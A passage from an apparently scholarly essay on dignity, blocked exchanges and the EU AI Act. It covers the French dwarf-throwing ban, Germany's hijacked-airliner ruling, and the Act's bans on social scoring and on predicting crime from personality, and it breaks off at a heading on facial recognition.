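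Critics object that selling a kidney expresses disrespect for the human body, which has a dignity and not a price, and this objection looks more robust. Brennan and Jaworski answer that money means different things in different cultures. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, they report, a husband shows disrespect if he does not pay his wife after sex. They conclude that if our own customs make kidney sales look degrading, and such sales would save thousands of lives, we should change the customs. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, concedes that symbols vary and that they matter less than large benefits, but argues that this does not refute the objection, because its basis is normative and not symbolic. For example, a man might pay someone to visit his sick mother so that he need not think about her. Even if local custom treats the payment as polite, he can still be criticised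 for his attitude to her.

The argument that customs vary is irrelevant to the town with 10,000 voters. Brennan and Jaworski hold that someone who may vote a certain way for free may also take $100 to do it. The law professor Ilya Somin agrees with most of their thesis but makes an exception for the votes of citizens and jurors. He argues that buyers are unlikely to pay for votes out of public spirit and will use them to serve themselves at the expense of representative government. *My contribution to the Cato Unbound symposium*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, summarizes his views.

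A cleverly designed market would not meet this objection. Even if a law limited each buyer to one extra vote, every voter who sold would have none and some others would have two. Any real market in votes moves political power from some citizens to others, which is what Satz objects to. Votes therefore come close to passing both tests. Brennan and Jaworski could still argue that a single sale which changes nothing is harmless, and they may be right about that sale. But their thesis is about the morality of individual acts, and a legislature has to choose a rule for all sales, which can be ruinous as a general practice even if one sale is innocent.

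The thesis does not affect Mill's argument either. Brennan and Jaworski say they do not know whether people may make themselves slaves without being paid. If it is wrong, they say, it is wrong because of the slavery, and payment is irrelevant. Mill could agree with all of this. The thesis is useful because it separates objections to payment from objections to the thing itself, and the stronger bans mostly rest on the second kind.

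A last argument for rights that nobody can sign away is that the option to give them up creates pressure to do so. Satz discusses a version of the *Titanic* on which passengers can buy a cheap ticket with no claim to a lifeboat. She supposes that they know the risk and can afford a better ticket, and she doubts that paternalism is a good enough reason to stop them. But once such tickets exist, employers can require their staff to travel on them. If the ship sinks, the other passengers will have to push people away from the boats. The right to a lifeboat therefore has to be inalienable to protect people who would never have chosen to give it up.

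Many uses of AI involve no sale, so objections to payment do not apply to them, but two of the other ideas do. The first is that people may be unable to waive some rights. Companies often get permission to analyse people's faces, messages or behaviour when users click "agree" on terms that few of them read, and Radin later extended her work to standard-form contracts in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*. If Mill is right about withdrawal, this consent should never be permanently binding, and if the *Titanic* argument is right, an employer should not be able to demand it as a condition of a job. The second idea is Walzer's, applied to information instead of money. A bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's friends, or a school that rejects a child because of the parents' shopping, lets a person's standing in one sphere decide what they get in another. Making the prediction more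 accurate would not remove this objection.

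## Dignity as a reason for a ban: dwarf-throwing and the hijacked airliner

A court may forbid work because of how it treats the worker, even if he earns good wages, can leave at any time and suffers no injury. Such a case falls outside both Mill's argument about contracts a person cannot leave and Walzer's argument about things money should not buy. European courts have relied on human dignity instead, using it against a nightclub act, a laser game and a law on hijacked aircraft. Dignity supports some of these decisions better than others.

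### Manuel Wackenheim's job

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, started work for a company that staged "dwarf-throwing" in discotheques. He wore protective clothing, and customers picked him up by a handle and threw him onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show at a local club. Three months later the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another show.

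Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and won at first. A court in Marseille found that the act did not offend human dignity. A court in Versailles held that, even if it did, a mayor needed a particular local reason to forbid it. The towns appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which upheld both bans on 27 October 1995.

In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the judges of the Conseil d'État held that respect for dignity is part of the public order that mayors have to protect. No French ruling had held this before, according to a conference programme that Morsang-sur-Orge (2025) published for the ruling's thirtieth anniversary. Dwarf-throwing used a disabled person, presented as such, as a projectile, and the judges found that this violated dignity whatever the local circumstances. They reached this view even though the organisers had taken safety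 precautions and Wackenheim, the man thrown, took part freely and for pay. The objection is therefore principle-based, since making the act safer or paying him more would not answer it.

The fuller reasoning comes from Patrick Frydman, the member of the court who gave it an independent opinion on the case. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, argued that the customers wanted to throw a person, specifically one with dwarfism, whose disability the advertising emphasised, and not just to throw a weight as far as possible. He thought this set the show apart from a circus act such as the human cannonball. It also mattered to him that the throwers were members of the public, often drunk, and not professional performers.

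Wackenheim, by contrast, argued in his complaint to the United Nations that dignity consists in having a job and that there was no work in France for people with dwarfism. Before he joined the company he had been lonely and unemployed. The job paid him 20,000 francs a month, gave him a place in a troupe and allowed him to have ambitions for the first time. After the bans he was out of work again. He could not join the police force of the interior ministry, which had urged mayors to stop the shows, because the force had a minimum height.

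Frydman admitted that this argument was morally embarrassing but thought it made no legal difference. He considered dignity absolute, so it could not depend on what each person thinks of it. A victim's consent to violence does not make the attacker innocent, and the law already protects people from themselves by making them wear seat belts. He thought the pay made things worse, because dignity should be outside commerce.

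The comparison with seat belts is poor. Wearing a seat belt barely inconveniences drivers and serves an aim nearly all of them share, whereas the ban took away Wackenheim's living. The comparison with violence is also weak, since boxers consent to being hit and boxing is legal. Frydman's best argument is that the shows humiliated a whole group. Wackenheim could consent for himself but not for everyone else with dwarfism, and the French association of people of short stature had publicly condemned the shows. This makes the case more like vote-selling, where a ban protects people outside the bargain. But if Wackenheim lost his job for the benefit of others, they owed him something in return, and Radin's double bind applies to him as much as to a poor kidney seller.

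In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee ruled most of Wackenheim's claims inadmissible and considered only whether the ban was discriminatory, so it did not settle who was right about dignity. It found that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because nobody else could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban was necessary for public order, including considerations of dignity. The committee knew that similar grounds might justify banning other activities that were still legal, but did not think this made the ban discriminatory.

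### Dignity as empowerment and dignity as constraint

Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword, two legal theorists, named the two sides of this dispute in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001). Dignity as empowerment supports people's claims to run their own lives and to have the means to do so. Dignity as constraint limits what may be done to people even when they agree to it. Wackenheim appealed to empowerment and the French state to constraint, so both could sincerely say they were defending his dignity. An essay on the case, *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, similarly describes a deep tension between human rights based on dignity and those based on agency.

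Both sides can appeal to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), his formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip and has her own reasons for making it. Kant also held that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a being with dignity has no equivalent.

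People who stress our ability to choose our own ends can use the formula to defend Wackenheim's choice. But the formula also covers how we treat ourselves, and Kant drew strict conclusions from this. For example, he thought it was wrong to sell a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth.

In the 1950s the German constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed a legal test based on the formula, under which dignity is violated when a particular person is reduced to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Constitutional Court has used versions of this test, known as the object formula, ever since.

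### Playing at killing in Bonn

Dignity as constraint can apply broadly. In 1994 the company Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players with laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns fired at sensors on the walls and on each other's jackets. The police authority banned firing at people, which it called "playing at killing", and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for each game.

Nobody had forced the players to take part, and the German courts accepted that the game did not degrade the opponent. According to the judgment in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*, the Federal Administrative Court thought the game was an affront to dignity because pretending to kill people could awaken or strengthen in players an attitude that denies everyone's right to respect. It added that nobody can waive a principle as important as dignity for entertainment.

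Omega argued that the ban violated EU law, because its equipment came from a British company and the game was legal in Britain. The German judges thought dignity so fundamental that they did not need to consider whether the ban was proportionate. The European Court of Justice did consider it, and upheld the ban on 14 October 2004. Its press release, *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004), explains that a member state may protect dignity in its own way even if other states see no problem. The court found the ban proportionate because it covered only the version of the game with human targets.

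The EU court accepted the German view of what the German constitution requires and checked only whether the ban went too far, so its judgment does not establish that laser games violate dignity. The German view is hard to defend. Whether the game changes players' attitudes is a factual question, but the authorities relied on what they took to be prevailing public opinion. Omega's first equipment had even been developed from a children's toy that anyone could buy.

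### The hijacked airliner

Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft threatened to crash into a Frankfurt skyscraper. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if someone was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop the attack. Six people challenged the law, arguing that they flew often and might one day be on such a plane.

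The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) starts from the constitution, which allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute. Any such statute must also respect human dignity, which is inviolable. The judges then applied the object formula. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. If the state shoots the plane down, it also treats them as objects, because it kills them to save others and decides whether they will live without giving them a say.

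The judges rejected several arguments for allowing a hijacked plane to be shot down. They called the idea that people who board a plane accept this risk "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another argument was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges answered that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it is left, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. They also rejected the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it openly treats people as part of a thing.

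Some lawyers argued that citizens have a duty to sacrifice themselves when the community's survival is at stake. The judges did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the law dealt with crimes and accidents, not attempts to destroy the state. They agreed with a final argument, that the state must also protect the people on the ground, but held that it may use only constitutional means.

The judgment's reasoning rules out weighing the number of people saved against the number killed, although the judgment never says so explicitly. Under that reasoning, every life has equal value, and killing the passengers violates their dignity even though it saves other people. If saving others cannot justify the killing, the number saved makes no difference.

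The judges also doubted that a minister would ever have reliable information. A pilots' association had told them that fighter pilots can see little of what happens inside another aircraft, and that the hijackers' intentions can usually only be guessed at until the end. This objection is about performance, so better surveillance would weaken it. The judges used it to reinforce a conclusion they could have reached without it.

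The judges treated a plane carrying only attackers differently. People who set out to kill others with an aircraft are responsible for what follows and can stop it at any time by turning away or landing. In the judges' view, shooting them down holds them to the consequences of their own choice, and so respects them as people who make choices. Since dignity did not forbid the shooting, the judges considered whether it was proportionate. They found that it could save lives, that nothing milder would work as well, and that the attackers' responsibility made it reasonable. They still struck down the whole provision, because the constitution did not then let the armed forces use military weapons for disaster relief.

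The comparison exposes a difficulty in the object formula. A surgeon who kills one patient to give organs to five others uses the patient's body to save them. The air force does not use the passengers in this way, because shooting down the plane would save just as many people on the ground if it had no passengers. Their deaths are a foreseen result of the rescue, so "killed as a means" is not quite accurate. The judgment's text also supports a more convincing reading, in which the law would have sorted innocent people in advance into those the state protects and those it may kill. The passengers would have lost their equal claim to protection through no act of their own.

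### Why an absolute right escapes proportionality

When a law limits an ordinary right, a court weighs the limit's benefits against its harms in the last step of the proportionality test, so a large enough benefit can justify a serious interference, but if the right is absolute, the court asks only whether the forbidden treatment took place.

The ban on torture allows no exceptions. In 2002 a police officer in Frankfurt had a suspect threatened with severe pain to make him reveal where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. The officer believed the boy was alive, but he was already dead. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) that the threat was inhuman treatment and that even the aim of saving a child could not justify it.

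All the difficult judgement then goes into defining which treatment violates dignity. The German judges say that this depends on the specific situation, and they reached opposite conclusions about shooting down a plane depending on who was on board. Such a distinction is legitimate if it concerns how the state treats people, as one based on responsibility for an attack does. But if judges decide that an act "does not really" violate dignity because it is so useful, they are weighing its benefits against its harms without saying so.

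EU law gives a similar protection to the core of rights that are not absolute. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights only if they respect the "essence" of the right and are proportionate. A law that destroys the essence is invalid, however important its aim. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU court held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it had found that storing records of who contacted whom, but not what they said, left the essence intact, though it struck down that law as disproportionate.

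This approach lacks a settled way to identify the essence of a right. Orwat and colleagues cite a study by the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who found that the EU court had not provided a clear framework for the essence of privacy or data protection. The German constitution also protects the essence of rights, but in the airliner judgment this gave no protection beyond proportionality, because the judges held that killing the attackers leaves the essence of the right to life unaffected as long as the killing is justified and proportionate.

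### Does dignity mean anything?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", that appeals to dignity in medical ethics either restate respect for persons and their autonomy or are mere slogans. The psychologist Steven Pinker extended the criticism in "The Stupidity of Dignity", a 2008 essay in The New Republic. He points out that ideas of dignity vary with time and place, and that people readily give up dignity for other things, for example when they agree to a colonoscopy. He adds that dignity can be harmful, because dictators and religious authorities suppress dissent in its name. He concedes that dwarf-throwing might encourage people to mistreat everyone with dwarfism, but he wants evidence of this before a government bans it.

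In *Dignity* (2012), the philosopher Michael Rosen separates several meanings of the word, among them inner worth, a composed bearing and the right not to be humiliated. Pinker's examples mostly concern bearing. A patient in an open-backed gown may look undignified, but a doctor who treats her considerately does not deny her worth. Staff may get a patient's informed consent to every procedure and still treat him with open contempt. BioEdge reports that the philosopher Linda Barclay argues against Macklin that treating people as social inferiors violates their dignity, and that respecting their autonomy is not enough to prevent this.

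In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that dignity is a rank, a high status that once belonged to nobles and that modern law has extended to everyone. Dignity in this sense differs from autonomy. For example, a court may send a criminal defendant to prison against her will, but it must first hear her side and answer it, because she has the standing to be heard.

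The claim that dignity adds nothing also fails in the two main cases. Respect for autonomy would have let Wackenheim keep his job, so dignity as constraint changed the outcome, whether or not for the better. Autonomy does not settle the airliner case, because neither the passengers nor the people on the ground have agreed to die. The theologian Paul Griffiths, in a reply to Pinker that Commonweal summarises, adds that autonomy is no simpler a concept than dignity. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate that Macklin started, finds that some of her critics misread her but that others argued forcefully that dignity has functions beyond respect for autonomy.

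Pinker's demand for evidence is fair when the objection is about a practice's consequences, so it counts heavily against the Bonn ban. It has less force when the objection is that a show publicly presents disabled people as things to throw, because the show itself is then the evidence.

### When the numbers are large

Suppose a hijacked plane with 100 innocent people on board is heading for a stadium with 50,000 people in it. Under the German ruling, no law may authorise the air force to shoot the plane down. Many people find this intolerable, because 50,100 people could die instead of 100.

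Uncertainty about the hijackers' plans does not remove the problem. If q is the chance that the attack will succeed and kill everyone on board and in the target, doing nothing costs q × (100 + G) lives on average, where G is the number of people in the target. Shooting costs 100. It therefore saves lives on average whenever

q > 100 / (100 + G).

If the target held 200 people, the minister would have to be more than 33% sure. If it held 50,000, being 0.2% sure would be enough. Doubts about the facts are therefore a good reason for restraint when the target is small, but only the principle can justify restraint when the target is a full stadium.

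Defenders of the ruling can reply that it concerns what a statute may permit in advance. The judges expressly left open how the criminal law would treat someone who gave the order anyway. German courts had faced a similar problem after the Frankfurt kidnapping, when they convicted the officers responsible for the threat but imposed only suspended fines. The state can thus refuse to plan the killing of innocent people and still show mercy to an official who breaks the rule in a catastrophe, although this approach relies on somebody to break the law.

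A more candid solution is to admit that the prohibition has a limit. Even Nozick, who treated rights as near-absolute constraints, left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The right would then not be strictly absolute, and nobody can say exactly where its limit lies. But it would still rule out the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, which is enough to support a ban on most practices, such as emotion recognition in offices, where a ban would not put many lives at risk.

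### Whose idea of dignity?

A majority that dislikes a practice can always call it undignified. Wackenheim's lawyer asked whether mayors were now supposed to be censors of public morality. Frydman took this risk seriously and gave examples of how opinion changes. In 1924 the Conseil d'État had allowed a mayor to ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". He added that a century ago people were more shocked by erotic shows than by the display of disabled people at fairs, and that the opposite is now true.

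He trusted judges to keep the concept narrow and thought it would not cover pornography, for instance. The concept has nevertheless spread from physical treatment to speech. In January 2014 the Conseil d'État relied partly on dignity when it allowed a ban on a show by the comedian Dieudonné, who had made antisemitic remarks in earlier performances. That decision may be defensible, but unlike the dwarf-throwing case, it did not concern how anyone was physically treated.

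Asking what is being done to whom is a better safeguard than trusting judges. A dignity argument supports a ban only if it identifies a form of treatment, described independently of its results, that denies a person's standing as someone whose life and reasons count equally. The claim that many people find a practice degrading fails this test because it doesn't describe any treatment. The ban on Omega's game also fails, because the claim that the game may make players callous describes a result. The dignity argument against the law on hijacked planes passes, because the law authorised the state to kill innocent people whose lives it was bound to protect. Dwarf-throwing is a borderline case. The treatment is clear enough, but Wackenheim denied that it lowered his standing, and overruling him on that point also lowers it. The ban is easier to defend as a protection for other people with dwarfism.

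Appeals to dignity require similar care with AI. Grozdanovski argues in *The ontological congruency in the EU’s data protection and data processing legislation* that dignity anchors the EU's rules on AI, and opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to it. Orwat and colleagues suggest that software may treat people as objects when it judges them by statistics about groups, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out criteria for when it does. Using group statistics cannot be enough on its own, since insurers have set premiums that way for centuries. A stronger complaint is that the person gets no reasons and has no chance to answer. But if an explanation and a fair appeal would restore that person's standing, the complaint supports a duty to provide them rather than a ban.

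## Social scoring and predicting crime from personality

A bank that scores loan applicants and a police force that scores residents both judge people partly by how others like them have behaved. The AI Act permits most scoring of this kind. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring and Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting crime from a profile or personality traits, but both bans are much narrower than they sound.

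### What the ban on social scoring covers

The ban on social scoring applies only when a practice meets several conditions at once. An AI system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or their personal or personality characteristics, including inferred or predicted ones. The score must lead to unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

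The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain these terms. Social behaviour includes almost anything people do in society, from volunteering to paying their debts. A one-off rating from a single setting normally falls outside the ban. Unfavourable treatment does not have to cause damage, so an extra fraud inspection is enough. The ban can apply even if the score is only one factor in a decision, provided it is important enough, and even if the score comes from another organisation, such as a credit agency. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the European Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

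The 2021 draft covered only public authorities, but the Parliament and the Council both proposed including private bodies. García Majado explains that private scoring can also harm fundamental rights. Under the final text, a life insurer may not raise an applicant's premium because of unrelated spending data from a bank.

A company can still defend its score if a supervisory authority investigates, but the provider and the deployer have to show that they used only relevant data and that any bad treatment was justified. The European Commission adds that following the rules for high-risk systems may help keep a score lawful. Because a company can argue its own case, this is closer to risk-based management than to a categorical ban.

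### A tax office and a housing office

Under Article 5(1)(c), it is lawful for a tax office to use AI to compare the income people declare with their property and bank records, and to audit the returns that look most suspicious. The data are relevant because tax depends on what people earn and own, and an audit is a modest burden for someone whose declared income does not match their records. If the office also used data on taxpayers' social habits or internet connections, the practice would match one of the guidelines' examples of prohibited scoring.

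Suppose a housing office ranks applicants for social housing by their social media posts and moves people down the list if they often write about parties. The ban applies because the posts come from an unrelated context, people's friendships, while a place on the list is supposed to depend on need. It would still apply if the office said it only moved other applicants up, because the Commission also counts favouring some people as unfavourable treatment of the rest.

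The ban doesn't apply if the housing office looks only at its own records of unpaid rent, because those are related to housing. But it does apply if the office removes a family from the list for five years over one late payment, because that treatment is disproportionate. The European Commission gives the similar example of a town that withdraws benefits from residents who return library books late or do too little volunteering.

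The rule about unrelated contexts closely matches Walzer's idea of separate spheres. Popularity online should not get someone a flat, even if people's posts predicted perfectly who would be a good tenant, so this objection is principle-based. The rule about disproportionate treatment is ordinary balancing, in which an official compares the seriousness of the behaviour with the severity of the response and may reach a different answer in each case.

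How closely the ban matches Walzer's view depends on what "unrelated" means. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the data have an apparent connection with the purpose of the score. If a statistical correlation counts as a connection, the ban will cover less as companies collect more data, because almost everything correlates with something. For example, if people who post after midnight turned out to pay their rent late, the time of their posts would become relevant to housing. Walzer would instead judge relevance by what housing is for, which does not change with the data.

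EU law on consumer credit avoids this difficulty. It allows lenders to consider income, expenses and other financial circumstances but forbids them to take information from social networks, even if it would predict repayment well. The ban applies the idea of a blocked exchange to information, and it is easier to enforce than a general rule about unrelated contexts.

Legislation can also weaken the separation. The Commission treats scoring as lawful when other laws specify the relevant data and ensure that the resulting treatment is proportionate, so a government can try to connect two spheres by statute. In one troubling example of lawful scoring from the guidelines, authorities may use data on people's behaviour in a refugee camp when deciding about their resettlement or employment, if they follow the procedures in migration law. It is hard to see why obedience in a camp should affect who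 gets a job.

Much social scoring was already unlawful under data protection law before the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles from a data protection think tank, compares the ban with the principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had no legal basis for a system that recorded signs of possible fraud. Data protection law often allows a new use of data if the person consents, but the AI Act's ban, in Article 5(1)(c), has no exception for consent.

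The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also answers part of Ebers's complaint that legislators added bans without evidence of harm. In a similar example from the guidelines, a tax authority uses criteria such as low income and dual nationality to identify suspected fraud, then stops payments and demands the money back, which leaves many families deep in debt.

### China's social credit system

According to Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, the European ban on social scoring was explicitly inspired by China's Social Credit System, which the Chinese government announced in 2014. In the popular picture, every citizen has a single score that rises with good deeds, falls with bad ones and determines whether they may travel or borrow money.

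China has no such national score. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2021 article *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a fragmented system that does not reward or punish everyone based on one overall score. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found in the same year that the system mostly dealt with companies' compliance with regulations. Individuals are more likely to encounter it through blacklists. Chinese courts keep the best-known one, which names people who can pay a court judgment but don't, and stops them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, have run local points schemes for residents.

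The courts' blacklist restricts people's travel because of an unpaid debt, so a failure in one area of life has consequences in another. Yet a European copy might not fall under Article 5(1)(c), because a clerk can add names to a list without AI. Banks, employers and welfare offices in Europe already score people for creditworthiness, productivity and possible fraud, and Genicot points out that the Act is not intended to prohibit these kinds of scoring.

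A general score for citizens would be objectionable even though China does not have one. The Heinrich Böll Foundation article warns that rulers could deduct points for spreading "fake news" and apply that label to any speech they dislike. They would also have an excuse to watch people more closely, because almost any private act might reveal something about a person's virtue. Safeguards might prevent these abuses, but the state would still be telling people whether they are good or bad citizens. The state can discourage speeding without judging a driver's whole character, because a fine condemns only what the driver did.

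The article takes a less definite position on banning private scores. It argues that people should be free to use apps such as Peeple, on which users rated each other's personal, professional and romantic lives, if they take part voluntarily and can refuse without unacceptable consequences. Peeple did not meet these conditions at first, because users could rate people without their consent.

People may also lose out by refusing, even when they are formally free to do so. Suppose that 100 job applicants have moral scores from 1 to 100 and can choose whether to disclose them. An employer assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average score of 50.5, so everyone with 51 or more gains by disclosing. The average among the silent applicants then falls to 25.5, so everyone with 26 or more gains by disclosing too. After a few more rounds, only the applicant with the lowest score has no reason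 to disclose, and employers take silence as a sign of the worst character. Economists call this process unravelling. As with cheap tickets on the *Titanic*, an option that nobody has to take puts pressure on everyone, so consent is a poor defence of moral scores wherever jobs or homes depend on them.

### When people accept moral scoring

Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, studied what makes people accept or reject such scores. A representative sample of 446 people in the United Kingdom rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it would be for AI to measure each of 17 traits, and how well they thought AI would do it. Ten of the traits were moral ones, such as bravery and sexism.

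About four in ten participants found it unacceptable for AI to measure moral traits, and 26% found it acceptable. They objected more to measuring mental health (49% against, 23% in favour) and less to measuring other personality traits (34% against, 30% in favour). Participants who expected AI to measure a trait well were also more willing to let it do so, with acceptance about 0.3 points higher for each extra point of expected quality.

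In two further experiments, with 495 and 496 participants, the researchers asked 30 questions about moral views. They sorted participants into 16 profiles by whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants then saw an unlabelled bar chart of how common each profile was among 131,015 people who had answered the same questions, and guessed which bar was theirs. In the first experiment, 88% underestimated how common their profile was. The error persisted in the second, even though participants could earn money for a correct guess.

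In the last experiment, the 506 participants tended to believe that AI would make more mistakes with unusual people, and the more strongly they believed this, the less accurately they expected it to score their own morals. Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people resist moral scoring partly because they wrongly think they are unusual. They doubt that better technology will fully overcome this resistance, since people may still feel unusual however accurate the scores become.

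These findings suggest that much of the public's objection is to how well the AI performs, which would make public opinion weak support for a permanent ban. But the questions were about measuring traits, not about how someone with a low score should be treated, which is the subject of Article 5(1)(c). Someone might happily let an app measure their generosity and still object if a landlord used the result. People can also want to be judged as individuals without believing that they are unusual, and the ban on predicting crime depends on that wish.

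### What police may and may not predict

Article 5(1)(d) forbids using an AI system to predict, based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics, that an individual will commit a criminal offence. The ban applies regardless of how the person is treated afterwards. Recital 42, which explains the ban in the Act's preamble, lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

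The ban therefore covers software that picks out likely terrorists by their age, nationality, address, car and marital status. It probably also covers a tool that rates children's risk of future violence by the scores of their siblings and friends, after which the police register and monitor the children. A tool that also uses other kinds of information may be lawful. The European Commission says this information must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that a police force cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact.

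The article also exempts tools that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For example, detectives who have found two people trying to buy guns on the dark web may use AI to combine crime maps with number-plate records of the suspects' cars, but they may not start with a list of names that software has drawn up from profiles alone.

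The Parliament had wanted a broader ban that also covered predictions based on a person's location or past offences. García Majado connects its failure to the interests of member states that already used such tools. The guidelines and a page of examples from the European Commission show how much the police may still do. They may use AI to:

- predict where and when burglaries are likely, as long as the result does not become part of an individual's profile;
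- score the risk that a detained young suspect will reoffend, and use the score when deciding what to do with the suspect;
- assess prisoners who are being considered for parole;
- search online posts for signs that particular people are becoming extremists, which the Commission does not regard as social scoring because the monitoring is limited to specific contexts.

Reoffending scores that escape the ban are still high-risk, but the Commission's examples place crime maps without individual profiles outside both the ban and the high-risk category. The Future of Privacy Forum's claim that systems which escape the ban are still high-risk is therefore too broad.

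Lawful tools can still make serious mistakes. The Commission's guidelines mention OxRec, a Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, as an example of the opportunities such systems offer the authorities. The Dutch probation service used it about 44,000 times a year. An investigation later found that its risk estimates were wrong in a quarter of cases, that it relied on outdated data and that it could discriminate. The justice ministry told the service to change it or stop using it.

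Nobody yet knows how the authorities will apply either ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, said the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still choosing the responsible authorities. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, but also said they had too little experience to judge it.

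### Judging people as individuals

Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says people should always be judged "on their actual behaviour". In a criminal trial, the presumption means the court must acquit unless the state proves that the defendant committed a particular offence. A prediction does not accuse anyone of a past offence, so the police could keep a list of likely burglars and still presume each of them innocent of every burglary so far. The ban needs the broader principle that the state should treat people as law-abiding until they give it a reason not to.

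This principle allows some burdens on innocent people. Airport staff, for example, search every passenger, so being searched does not mark anyone out as a likely criminal. A profile does, often because of things people cannot change, such as where they were born.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer challenged the idea behind this objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that all judgements about people rely on generalisations, including those that seem to concern only the individual. A judge who refuses bail to a man with three convictions for burglary relies on how people with such records usually behave, and a jury that believes an eyewitness relies on how often eyewitnesses are right. If everyone has to generalise, the choice is between good generalisations and bad ones, and a computer may make better ones than a judge. But Schauer accepted that there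 can be good reasons not to use some traits, such as race, even where they have some predictive value.

Schauer is right that being judged as an individual cannot mean being judged without generalisations. But people also distinguish between kinds of evidence that are equally accurate. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo at which most spectators have not paid. If only 10 of 1,000 spectators bought a ticket, a woman chosen at random is 99% likely to have sneaked in, yet few of us would fine her for that reason alone. We might well fine her on the word of a guard who is right only 95% of the time.

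David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation based on incentives in 2012. If courts fined people because of the size of the crowd, the woman would be fined whether or not she had bought a ticket, so she would have no reason to buy one. The guard's evidence depends on what she did, because he would probably not have accused her if she had paid.

This gives the preamble's principle a defensible meaning, which is that the state should rely on evidence that people can influence by obeying the law. A past conviction meets this standard because the person could have avoided it, but a birthplace or a brother's criminal record does not. The difference matters even if Schauer is right that both kinds of evidence support generalisations.

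The Act follows this principle only in part. The guidelines allow a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial to use a tool trained on factors such as age group, income and employment, as well as criminal records. The Commission reasons that verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. But those facts concern the offence under investigation, and they do not make a low income better evidence of whether the suspect will commit another. The suspect is also still presumed innocent. A more consistent law would restrict which factors go into the score as well as whom the authorities may score.

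### Would a perfect prediction wrong anyone?

Even very accurate tools produce many false alarms when used to predict something rare. Suppose the police score 100,000 residents, of whom 1,000 will commit a serious offence. A tool that flags 99% of the future offenders and 1% of the other residents will flag 990 people from each group, so half the people flagged will not commit a serious offence.

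If a tool that never made mistakes predicted that Anna would stab Ben on Friday unless someone stopped her, the police could warn Ben or guard his house, and it is hard to see how this would wrong Anna. Sending her to prison on Tuesday would be harder to justify, because she would not yet have done anything to deserve it. The philosopher Christopher New argued in 1992 that punishing people before a crime need not be unjust if we can be certain that they will commit it. Saul Smilansky replied that respect for people requires us to give them the chance to remain innocent until the last moment, even when we are sure that they will commit the crime.

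If Smilansky is right, the objection to punishing people for predicted crimes is principle-based. The objection to using predictions to protect possible victims is mostly performance-based, since it depends on how many innocent people the police would bother or stigmatise. Article 5(1)(d) forbids predictions based solely on a profile in both cases, so the ban needs a further justification.

Distrust of case-by-case judgement can be a reason to ban tools that predict crime from personality. If the police stop someone because a tool predicted a stabbing, and no stabbing happens, nobody can check whether it would have happened otherwise. Researchers can test a tool on old records, but once police act on its predictions, they remove the evidence that would show whether it still works. Mistakes are therefore hardest to detect among the people whom the police treat as dangerous. A ban also sacrifices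 relatively little, because police may still act on real evidence against someone.

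## Facial recognition in public places

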